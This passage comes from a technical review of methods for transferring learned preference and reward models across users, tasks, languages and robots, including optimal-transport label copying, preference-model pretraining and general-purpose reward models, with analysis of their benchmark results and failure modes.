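| 4 | 0.581 | 0.605 | 0.606 | 0.633 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.710 |

For the new type, the benefit of response times grew from 2 points with four examples to 7 points with 16. This is useful evidence because the response times came from people rather than from the drift-diffusion model. However, the features were built from participants' earlier ratings of every food, so the model already had each participant's tastes and only had to infer how they traded off the two foods in an option.

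Decision times would be harder to measure for an assistant's users. The drift-diffusion formula covers only the time spent deciding, but a user who compares two long responses spends most of the time reading them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

### Different users who give the same answers

A handful of comparisons may reveal little about a user. In the Pets data, the two users agree on the best and the worst animal and disagree only about the middle two. If one ranks them cats, dogs, birds, rabbits and the other ranks them cats, birds, dogs, rabbits, then only one of the six possible pairs, dogs against birds, separates the two rankings. If the context contains four pairs picked independently at random, there is a 48% chance that this pair is missing, in which case the two users give identical answers if neither makes a mistake.

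VPL's perfect score on all pairs is surprising because its contexts contained only one to four examples, and no method could identify the user every time from contexts picked this way. The experiment's contexts must have been more informative than random pairs, or the text must have contained another clue to the user's identity.

If the users answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the other pairs do carry some information. Suppose each user scores the animals 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference. The first user prefers cats to dogs by 1 point and chooses cats 73% of the time, while the second prefers them by 2 points and chooses cats 88% of the time. Enough answers about cats and dogs would therefore tell the two users apart, as the strict convexity of G implies. But reaching 95% confidence would take roughly 40 answers, compared with six or seven about dogs and birds. Response times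 would help a little, because the first user would take about 21% longer on average to choose between cats and dogs.

Asking about dogs and birds in the first place is much more efficient. VPL can choose its questions by estimating which set of comparisons would give the most information about the user's code. In simulated tasks, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. This only works if some source users disagreed about dogs and birds and the training data recorded their disagreement. Otherwise, the encoder isn't trained to give the two users different codes, and both get an assistant that follows the more common ranking.

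## Transferring preferences without new labels

ANOLE and VPL still need a few target labels, but other methods try to do without them. Zero-shot transfer can mean applying a finished reward model to a new task, as when a model trained on English labels scores answers in another language. A developer can also produce labels for the target task by correspondence, using labelled source clips and unlabelled recordings of the target task. A program matches the target clips to the source clips and copies the preferences across. Suppose a person preferred a clip of a robot arm pulling a drawer to a clip of the arm waving beside it. If two door clips match these two, the program labels the one that matches the drawer-pulling clip as better. The developer then trains a reward model on the copied labels.

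### Matching by distances within each set

Optimal transport finds the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are clips. Each source clip starts with an equal share of the quantity, and each target clip must receive an equal share. A transport plan T is a table in which T_ij is the amount moved from source clip i to target clip j. In ordinary optimal transport, the cost of each move is the amount times the distance between the two clips. A large T_ij in the best plan then means that clips i and j match.

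This requires a distance between a source clip and a target clip. If seven numbers describe each moment of the drawer task and nine describe each moment of the door task, there is no obvious way to measure one. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by comparing only distances within each set. Its best plan minimises

Σ [d_S(i, i′) − d_T(j, j′)]² × T_ij × T_i′j′

where d_S is the distance between two source clips, d_T is the distance between two target clips, and the sum covers every combination of the four. Clips that lie far apart in the source task should therefore match clips that lie far apart in the target task.

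Rotating, shifting or reflecting a set doesn't change the distances within it, so it doesn't affect the quality of any match. Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, point out that this is useful in many applications but a "curse" when several matches are equally good and only one is right. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the distance is the same for both. When they matched two collections of handwritten digits, the method confused 6s with 2s, probably because one is close to a mirror image of the other. Adding a term that compares individual pixels reduced the confusion.

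### PEARL

Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to copy preferences between simulated robot-arm tasks. On Meta-World, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take four source clips, two from an expert controller and two from a random one, with preference labels for all six pairs.
2. Sort the target clips into two groups by similarity and draw two clips from each group.
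3. Measure the distances within each set of four, using the raw lists of states and actions, and find the best transport plan.
4. For each pair of target clips j and j′, add up the labels of all source pairs i and i′, weighting each by T_ij × T_i′j′.
5. Rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, and round each one to 0 or 1.

The program then draws new target clips and repeats the matching until it has enough labels.

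In an example with two clips in each set, source clip 1 is better than source clip 2. A label of 0 means that the first clip of a pair is better, and 1 means that the second is. The plan sends 0.4 from each source clip to the target clip with the same number and 0.1 to the other. The label for the target pair (1, 2) is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, and the label for (2, 1) is 0.16. Rescaling turns these values into 0 and 1, which both mean that target clip 1 is better. A plan with a much less certain match, using 0.26 and 0.24 in place of 0.4 and 0.1, gives the same final labels. The soft labels from step 4 contain information about how certain the match is, but rescaling removes it before the labels are used to train the reward model.

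PEARL's reward model allows for wrong labels by predicting, for each step of a clip, the mean and variance of a normal distribution rather than a single reward. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the means and, with a smaller weight, to rewards sampled from the distributions. A further term keeps the variances from shrinking to zero. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses the predicted rewards to train a policy from stored recordings, without further practice.

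The table gives results when the source task is pressing a button. The last three columns show the resulting policy's percentage success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Target task | Copied labels that were correct (%) | Copied labels, ordinary reward model | Copied labels, noise-tolerant model | True labels, ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 87.0 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
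| Close a door | 78.0 | 59.6 | 78.4 | 94.8 |
| Open a drawer | 76.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 69.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

Across ten combinations of source and target, 74.9% of the copied labels were correct. Policies trained on them with the noise-tolerant model succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for policies trained on true labels. Copying labels by direct similarity between source and target clips worked much worse, succeeding 38.1% of the time on the Meta-World tasks, compared with 84.0% for PEARL. Success rates varied widely between runs. For closing the door with the ordinary reward model, the standard deviation was 49 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most runs must have either almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

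These results depend on the target recordings. For Meta-World, Liu and colleagues took them from PEBBLE agents that had trained on 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels for the target task. The transfer used no target labels, but the recordings already contained competent attempts at the goal, which a developer with a new task would not have. The reward model only had to favour good behaviour already in the data, which may be why sweeping succeeded 80% of the time even though almost a third of the copied labels were wrong.

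More source data did not improve the labels. With 4, 8 and 16 source clips, average accuracy on two combinations was 81.8%, 81.3% and 81.8%, so most of the errors probably come from the matching. Accuracy was lower when the tasks were less alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and a learned measure of task distance. The researchers add that PEARL does worse across large gaps, such as those between simulated walking and running robots.

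### PrefO2O

Raw states and actions are a poor basis for matching if two robots have different joints or the objects behave differently. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, therefore match pairs of clips in a learned space. They first train three networks together on the source tasks:

- The trajectory encoder converts a clip into a short list of numbers, z. Each task has its own small input layer, so robots with different numbers of joints can share the rest of the network.
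- The preference encoder takes the difference between two clips, z_A − z_B, and compresses it into a code from which another network has to reconstruct the difference. Training also requires the code to predict the human label. A further term makes the averages and spreads of the codes similar across source tasks, so that they reveal less about which task a pair came from.
- The meta reward model scores z and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss. Despite its name, it has no inner and outer updates like MAML's and simply learns from all the source labels pooled.

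On the target task, the agent trains with PEBBLE, starting from the pretrained trajectory encoder and reward model. The preference encoder stays frozen so that the codes keep their meaning. The system encodes pairs of clips from the agent's attempts and matches them to the source pairs with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Each target pair then receives the label (first better, second better or equal) whose source pairs have the largest total weight for it in the transport plan.

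The reward model trains on these labels with a confidence weight for each one:

weight = winning share of the vote × exp(−e / ē)

Here e is the error in reconstructing the target pair's difference from its code, and ē is the average error for source pairs. If the winning label has 80% of the vote and e equals ē, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.29. If e is three times ē, the weight falls to 0.04, because the pair is unlike anything in the source data. The system also starts with batches in which only 20% of the pairs are unfamiliar and raises that share during training.

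Wang and colleagues used 100 human labels per source task, from graduate students and staff with some experience in robot manipulation. There were usually two or three source tasks, for a total of 200 or 300 labels. The eight target tasks covered manipulation on two benchmarks, Meta-World and Robosuite, and a simulated walker. They report that, in five runs per experiment, PrefO2O beat PEARL throughout and matched or exceeded agents trained on the true reward. Those agents started from scratch, so part of PrefO2O's advantage comes from its pretrained networks rather than the copied labels. Without the pretrained reward model, PrefO2O learned more slowly at first but caught up later in several tasks.

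When the source and target tasks used different robot bodies, PrefO2O lost 5 to 15 percentage points, while PEARL's label accuracy collapsed. To run PEARL across bodies, the researchers padded the shorter inputs with zeros. Padding does not change the distances within a set, so it cannot have harmed the matching. PEARL's accuracy probably fell because raw distances mean different things for different robots. The comparison was also harder for PEARL than its original experiments, because its target clips now came from the agent's own practice. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation with PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL's policies.

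Using one source task often worked nearly as well as using several, but the result depended on which task was used. A developer would have no target labels to check whether they had chosen a good one.

Wang and colleagues also retested Hejna and Sadigh's MAML method with the same 300 source labels. It performed poorly on every task, even though it also received 100 human labels on each target task, which PrefO2O did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of source data and say the original method needed roughly ten thousand labels. Hejna and Sadigh actually used 1.5 million, 5,000 times as many as in the retest. They also used at least twice as many target labels in their manipulation experiments with scripted feedback. The retest is good evidence that MAML cannot learn a useful starting point from a few hundred labels, but it is little evidence of how the two methods would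 compare with plentiful source data.

### A perfect match that reverses every preference

Matching by distances within each set can produce labels that are exactly wrong. Suppose a single number describes how much better the first clip in each pair is than the second. Three source pairs have differences of −1, 0 and 2, and three target pairs have differences of 1, 0 and −2.

| Source pair | Source label | Matching target pair | Copied label | True target label |
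|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Second clip better | 1 | Second clip better | First clip better |
| 0 | Equal | 0 | Equal | Equal |
| 2 | First clip better | −2 | First clip better | Second clip better |

The distances among the source pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and so are the matching distances among the target pairs. The match therefore has a cost of zero, but it reverses both preferences. The algorithm rejects the match that keeps the signs right (−1 with −2, 0 with 0 and 2 with 1) because its cost is 4/9.

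Adding every pair in both orders removes the bias toward the wrong answer but does not produce the right one. Both sets then contain −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the correct and reversed matches both fit perfectly. Nothing distinguishes 2 from −2 for a solver that starts from a completely even plan, as PEARL's does, so it would send equal amounts to both, and the votes for the two clips would cancel.

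In a similar case with simulated robots, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, trained a two-legged walker to imitate a running cheetah by minimising the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between their movements. Depending on the random seed, the walker learned to move either forwards or backwards. Both movements fit the cheetah's, so a person had to know which direction was wanted to pick the right one.

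PEARL matches individual clips rather than pairs. If the numbers in the example are the quality of three source clips and three target clips, the match that preserves all distances reverses all three comparisons among the target clips. PEARL can distinguish the correct order from its reverse only if the pattern of distances among good clips differs from the pattern among bad ones. If expert clips resemble each other more than random clips do in both tasks, the distances show which group is which. If the good clips are the more varied group in the target task, the match reverses the order. Copied labels were more than 60% correct in all ten combinations, so the distance patterns must usually have helped. PEARL also matches many small groups of clips separately, so an occasional reversal adds noise to the labels without reversing the whole reward.

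In PrefO2O, the problem is worse because swapping the two clips in a pair reverses both the sign of the difference and the label. If the order of the clips is random, the set of differences is nearly symmetric, and its shape contains almost no information about which sign is good. The codes do contain this information, since they have to predict the source labels, but the matching step uses only the distances between them. The confidence weights would not detect a reversal either, because the winning share is 100% when every vote is wrong in the same way, and the reconstruction error does not depend on the label.

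The copied labels were still more accurate than PEARL's, so something in practice must favor the correct labels over the reversed ones. The encoder may give the two kinds of preference differently shaped clusters, since nothing in its training prevents this. The pretrained reward model also starts with some information about which behavior is preferred, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the version without it eventually caught up in several tasks. Wang and colleagues do not discuss reversal. A simple safeguard would be to discard a copied label when the network that predicts source labels from the codes predicts a different one.

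Another remedy, when all the clips or pairs lie in one space, is ordinary optimal transport. In the example, the correct match moves the points a total distance of 2 and the reversed match moves them 6, so ordinary transport keeps the signs right. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to copy labels within a single task. A network pretrained on videos of everyday human activity places all the clips in the same space. On four Meta-World tasks, copying 10 labels to 50,000 unlabelled pairs raised the average success rate from 31.0% to 67.6%, compared with 80.1% when all the pairs had true labels. The ten labels come from the target task, so they fix the direction, but needing them means the method is not zero-shot.

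### Matching movements and matching goals

Even a correct match between movements can copy the wrong preference. Suppose the source task is to open a door, the target task is to close it, and both tasks have the same recorded clips. Matching each clip to itself is optimal under both ordinary and Gromov-Wasserstein transport, but the copied labels then favour opening the door. A better matching algorithm would not help, because the unlabelled clips are the same whichever outcome the person wants.

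Unlabelled recordings contain some information about the goal if whoever made them was pursuing it, as PEARL's PEBBLE agents were. PrefO2O lacks this information because its agent trains on the copied labels. It seems to rely on general qualities that make a movement good in many tasks. In the learned codes, the direction that separates preferred clips from rejected ones was associated with getting closer to the object, taking a direct path and, more weakly, moving smoothly. One pair from the sweeping task matched a pair from the window task because the better clip in each approached the object more efficiently. Another matched a pair from the door task because the arm engaged the object in the better clip of each pair.

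Such qualities may be enough when the scene allows only one useful action. For example, a robot arm that grasps and moves a closed door can only open it. A half-open door would be a harder test, because one person might want it open and another might want it closed. Neither PEARL's experiments nor PrefO2O's include a pair of tasks with the same scene and opposite goals.

Wang and colleagues assume that human preferences have a common structure across a family of related tasks, and they leave open what happens when a target task depends on qualities absent from every source task. Fickinger and colleagues state more exactly what two tasks must share. Their theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal up to an isometry (a transformation, such as a reflection, that preserves distances) if matched states and actions have the same rewards and consequences, and the two tasks begin in matched states.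 A developer could check the consequences by running the robot, but checking the rewards requires labels for the target task or some other statement of the goal.

A few labels would be enough to detect a complete reversal of the copied labels. Suppose that 75% of the copied labels are correct, about the average for PEARL, and that a person makes mistakes on 10% of pairs. The person and the copied labels will then agree on 70% of pairs, or on 30% if the copied labels are reversed. A majority over 15 random pairs correctly shows whether they are reversed 95% of the time. Real labels can also be added to the training data. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 100 labels, of which up to 20 were true and the rest copied. These models did much better than models trained on the true labels alone. On the window-opening task, a model trained on a mixture with only five true labels did better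 than one trained on 100 true labels.

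## Pretrained and general-purpose reward models

Developers of language-model assistants usually start the reward model from a pretrained language model, which is a simpler form of transfer than copying labels between tasks. They replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a score, then train the network on comparisons of responses. The network can already represent the meaning of a response, so the comparisons only have to teach it which responses people prefer. Some developers first train the reward model on millions of cheap comparisons on many subjects, before it sees any labels for the target task.

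### Votes and reverted edits as labels

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this stage preference model pretraining. They built 8.3 million pairs from public websites. They paired answers to the same question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the one with clearly more votes as better. They compared Reddit comments in the same way. They also took Wikipedia sections that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism, and counted the restored text as better than the text it replaced.

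They then fine-tuned the reward models on smaller data sets covering summaries, plausible endings to a passage, and five kinds of ethical judgement. With 500 target pairs, the extra pretraining stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but made no difference for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. They measured the benefit as extra accuracy at a fixed number of labels, so their results don't give a single figure to compare with the twentyfold saving that Hejna and Sadigh reported.

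Askell's group also got better transfer by splitting each ranked pair in the pretraining data into two simpler comparisons. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the model learned to rank the tag "good" above "bad" for A, and "bad" above "good" for B. Compared with pretraining on the rankings themselves, this raised accuracy on the target data by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

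They explain that a detailed ranking may conflict with the target task, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this on 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. They pretrained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Models pretrained with more swaps needed more labels, and with enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. A model that had only learned to separate the top half of the list from the bottom half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order. Coarse pretraining therefore gives up some of the possible benefit to reduce the risk of negative transfer.

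Pretraining on comparisons alone helped when target labels were very scarce, but with more labels the model did worse than one without this pretraining. Askell and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to predict the text of the better response, word by word. They suspect that comparisons alone teach shallow cues such as length.

### What improves with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, repeated the idea on a larger scale. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora. The Stack Exchange version did best on all five benchmarks. They then gathered 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on them. The results fell into three groups:

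- On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but wrong or off the point, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, the 72-billion model improved across the board. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion model failed to generalise to any of them.
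- On tests of subjective preference, more data did not reduce the loss at any size, and it sometimes increased it.

Response length explains part of the third result. Early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where people had preferred the longer response, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. Further training mainly raised the second figure, so the model came to depend less on length, but many of the people and programs that label subjective tests still favour long answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. More data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues have no firm explanation for that.

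Their fine-tuning experiments come closest to measuring how many fewer labels are needed. The table compares 72-billion-parameter reward models with and without the Stack Exchange stage. Each entry gives the accuracy without that stage, then with it, and the last column gives the average change over all 18 tests of reward-model accuracy.

| Target labels | Real users' preferences | Mathematics | Code | Average change (points) |
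|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 | +3.3 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 | +1.4 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 | +0.3 |

The benefit of pretraining shrinks as target labels accumulate, as one would expect of a prior. With pretraining, the model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2's 7,000 labels beat the unpretrained model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's 100,000 on 16 of the 18 tests. Without pretraining, the HelpSteer2 model beat it on only five. The data sets differ in more than size, so these results don't establish that pretraining cuts the number of labels needed more than tenfold. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2 under strict guidelines, while an AI model labelled UltraFeedback. A reliable estimate would need subsets of different sizes from the same data set.

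### Checking forty million pairs

WorldPM kept to one good source. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public data sets and tried to remove the bad labels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Human annotators check a small set of pairs, using search engines, code execution and other tools.
2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the human labels show where it makes mistakes.
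3. The system finds unchecked pairs that resemble those mistakes. Language models label them, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the reward model screens the remaining tens of millions. Language models judge the pairs on which it disagrees with the original label, and a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provides another filter.

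Filtering left 26 million pairs. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Humans did not label most of those pairs, but in an experiment on the first round, filtering by humans raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

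The released models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 26 million pairs, so comparing them shows which abilities depend on the size of the base model. The reward models started from the language models Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Scores are percentages.

| Ability | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 58.2 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
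| Questions with several right answers | 34.0 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Judging substance when style misleads | 54.8 | 70.1 | 86.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 40.0 | 49.1 | 66.2 |
| Real users' preferences | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Difficult reasoning | 66.3 | 67.3 | 75.5 |
| Difficult mathematics | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |

Within the Qwen3 family, a larger model was much better at recognising factual errors and ignoring style, but no better at difficult mathematics. Agreement with real users did improve with size here, by about 5 points, probably because much of the Skywork collection compares chatbot responses, which are closer to what the test covers than Stack Exchange votes are.

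### Pretraining without preferences

Askell's group had noticed that pretraining on pairs of one human-written and one machine-written text sometimes transferred better than pairs of human texts. The label there only records who wrote what. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built a whole pretraining stage on labels of this kind. Their method, POLAR, collects responses from a large pool of language models. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses from one model (A₁ and A₂) and a response from another (B). The reward model reads two responses at a time, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it so that

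r(prompt, A₁, A₂) > r(prompt, A₁, B)

The reward model learns to score how likely two responses are to have come from the same source. Nobody has to label which response is better, so training data is practically unlimited.

A developer turns similarity into a reward by providing a reference response for each prompt, written by a person or a strong language model. A short fine-tuning stage then uses human rankings of three responses. The best response serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

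Across models with 50 million to a billion parameters, the pretraining loss L fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

so a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. The fit is close, but it describes the loss on telling models apart, which isn't the quantity a user cares about.

POLAR's most striking result is on predicting human rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 81.0% accuracy on science and technology questions, against 54.8% for the best of the established reward models. The test gave the top-ranked response as a reference and asked which of the next two responses people had preferred. The other models could see the reference in their prompt but had not been trained to use it. When Dou and colleagues skipped the pretraining and kept only the fine-tuning, the model did about as well as the full version on this test, so the advantage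 there evidently comes from the reference and the fine-tuning.

Pretraining the reward model improved the policy trained with it. The initial language model averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. Training it with a conventional reward model fitted to the same human rankings raised the average to 59.7. Adding reference responses raised it to 60.8, and adding pretraining raised it to 63.2. Pretraining therefore accounts for a little over a third of the total gain. Imitating the reference responses directly gave no improvement, so their benefit came from their use in the reward model.

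### Written criteria

Developers can show a reward model what they want with a reference response, or they can describe it in writing. A criteria-following reward model takes a list of requirements as input and evaluates the response against them, so a new task may need only a new paragraph of text rather than new labels. For example, the user whose screen reader handles tables badly could ask for no tables in one sentence.

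Liu and colleagues found that written criteria help human judges as well. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw a task description, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair. Adding search engines and other tools raised the gain to 3.2 points.

It is less clear that a reward model needs written criteria to judge well. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores responses against written criteria, reached 54.4%, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama reached 66.2% without them. But in that test the user's prompt already states the requirement, so any reward model can read it. Written criteria should matter more for preferences that a user doesn't repeat in every prompt, or that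 contradict what most people like. Comparisons remain useful for preferences that people find hard to put into words.

### Other languages, subjects and robots

A reward model built on a multilingual language model can score text in languages for which it has no preference labels. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on one language and used them unchanged to train policies in others. On summaries and open-ended dialogue, human judges preferred the resulting models to unaligned ones in up to about 70% of cases, and a reward model trained on a different language sometimes gave better results than one trained on the policy's own language. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a later benchmark in 23 languages, found that reward models perform markedly worse outside English, especially in languages with little text online. These findings are compatible because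 a reward model can make more mistakes in a language and still improve a policy that had no preference training.

Preferences can also carry over between subjects. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, it predicted the preferences of chatbot users as well as one trained on all the boards (62.9% against 62.8%). It scored less than two points lower on two broader benchmarks and 2.5 points higher on a third. Voters on a mathematics board apparently value much the same qualities in an answer as other people do, such as correctness and relevance to the question.

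What such a model may lack is the knowledge to tell whether a specialised answer is correct. *DogeRM* (2024) adds this knowledge by merging models. Take a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned on mathematics, both derived from the same base model. For the layers they share, the merged weights are an average:

θ_merged = λ × θ_reward + (1 − λ) × θ_maths

The merged model takes its scoring layer from the reward model alone. Two fine-tuned copies of one network usually stay close enough that their average keeps some of the abilities of both, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. The merged model judged mathematics and code better without any preference labels from those subjects. A developer still needs a specialist model built on the same base and some labelled examples to choose the averaging weight λ.

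General-purpose reward models are harder to build for robots, because a model that reads joint positions is tied to one body. The general robotic reward models of 2025 and 2026 avoid this by taking video and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", as input. Their main problem is a shortage of failed attempts to train on, since most recorded robot data shows tasks being done correctly. *ReWiND* (2025) creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its progress. It used the resulting rewards to adapt two-armed robots to new tasks and reported a fivefold improvement over the pretrained policies. *RoboReward* (2026) cuts successful videos short or pairs them with mismatched instructions, and trains 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on the results. These methods need many recordings with descriptions, but a new task that resembles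 the old ones may need only a one-sentence instruction. They also address the opposite-goals problem that makes PEARL and PrefO2O fail, because "open the door" and "close the door" are different inputs even when the scene is the same.

### Open-ended prompts need a reward model more than mathematics does

A developer can use a broad reward model to train new policies on prompts that nobody has labelled. For mathematics, a simple program called a verifier can instead check the final answer against a known solution. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two kinds of reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama.

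| Prompts and reward | School competition maths (MATH500) | Harder competition maths (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
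| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five kinds of training gave similar gains in mathematics and code. A model trained on chat prompts, with no correct answers to check against, did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics with a verifier. Conversation scores on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, and the highest required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter policy. A different AI judge gave all the models lower conversation scores but ranked them in the same order (8.9 for mathematics with a verifier and 21.9 for chat with the reward model).

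Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on open-ended tasks "require" a reward model, which is a little too strong. Training on mathematics with a verifier instead of a reward model raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the way to the best score. The rest of the gain did require a reward model, but the reward model added little when all the prompts were mathematics.

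The mathematical result is also weaker evidence about reward models than it first seems. A thousand chat prompts were enough for most of the gain on MATH500, which suggests that training brought out an ability the language model already had. A policy that has to learn something new, or solve problems the reward model cannot judge, may well depend more on a verifier. The verifier's small lead on the harder competition problems is slight evidence of this. The experiments also left out long chains of reasoning and multi-step tasks, where much of the current training effort goes.

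### What the base model passes on

A reward model's judgments depend partly on its base model, even after extensive training. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models have different base models and were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, yet they differ by 16 points in judging substance over style. When Yin's group trained policies with smaller Skywork models, scores on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 61.2 to about 54, while scores on Arena-Hard stayed level or rose slightly. The choice of base model therefore also affects the policy's performance, though not on every benchmark.

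Those differences are mostly in ability, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports differences in values. The researchers compared how ten open reward models scored words that psychologists associate with agency, such as competence and independence, or with communion, such as warmth and social ties. Models built on Llama leaned towards agency, and those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards communion. The gap remained when the preference data and training procedure were the same, and the researchers traced it to the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words.

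This is the prior from the Bayesian argument, except that no developer chose it. Preference labels can correct it when they contain relevant evidence, but most comparisons concern accuracy or helpfulness and provide little evidence about whether independence matters more than warmth. On such questions, the reward model relies on what it inherited from its base model. The risk grows when many developers use the same base model. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on one popular leaderboard shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

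Comparisons that are cheap to collect also introduce biases. Early in training, WorldPM favored long answers more strongly than the voters it learned from did, and weakening this bias took millions of comparison pairs. A developer with only a few hundred labels for the target task could not have weakened it.

### Does broad pretraining replace meta-learning?

Wang and colleagues hope for a "unified representation of human preferences" that would need only a little fine-tuning for any particular task. Cai and colleagues think that fitting more data is the wrong approach for individual users, and that a reward model has to learn how to adapt.

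The case for pretraining alone rests partly on meta-learning's weak results. Meta Reward Modeling uses embeddings from a pretrained reward model, and with the same embedding it beat a single shared model by less than a point on new PRISM users. MAML's lead in the multilingual experiments also shrank in the larger language model. If meta-training mainly produces features that many tasks can use, a network trained on much of the internet and 26 million comparisons may already have them. Pretraining is also simpler, since it needs no record of who gave which label and no gradient through an inner step, and developers can download the resulting model.

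Users disagree, and a reward model trained on their pooled preferences averages them, however much data it gets. This may explain the flat results on subjective preference in WorldPM, although a mismatch between forum voters and chatbot users would also produce them. Fine-tuning on a new user's labels is supposed to correct the averaging, but a model can easily overfit to a handful of labels, which is the reason to use meta-learning. Without meta-learning, the model from Cai's group did worse on new users than the shared model, even with the same pretrained embedding. With 100 labels, MAML beat joint training in the multilingual experiments, although both started from the same pretrained network.

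On this evidence, broad pretraining works better than meta-learning for preferences that most people share. Correctness, relevance and resistance to misleading style all improved with more data or larger models, and no meta-learning method has shown comparable gains on them. Pretraining has not replaced meta-learning for preferences on which people differ, because pooled comparisons don't record who wants what. But the advantage of meta-learning there is so far less than a point on real users, and it might disappear if users could write down what they want. None of these studies compared pretraining, meta-learning and a version that is given a sentence or two from each user, all on the same users with the same pretrained reward model and the same few labels.

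## When a learned reward stays correct in a new environment

A reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly in one environment can still produce the wrong behaviour when a policy trains on it in another. This can happen even when what people want stays the same and only the dynamics (the rules that determine which state follows an action) change. Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual measure for language-model reward models, tests only how well the model predicts people's choices.

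### A reward that fits every label and picks the wrong action

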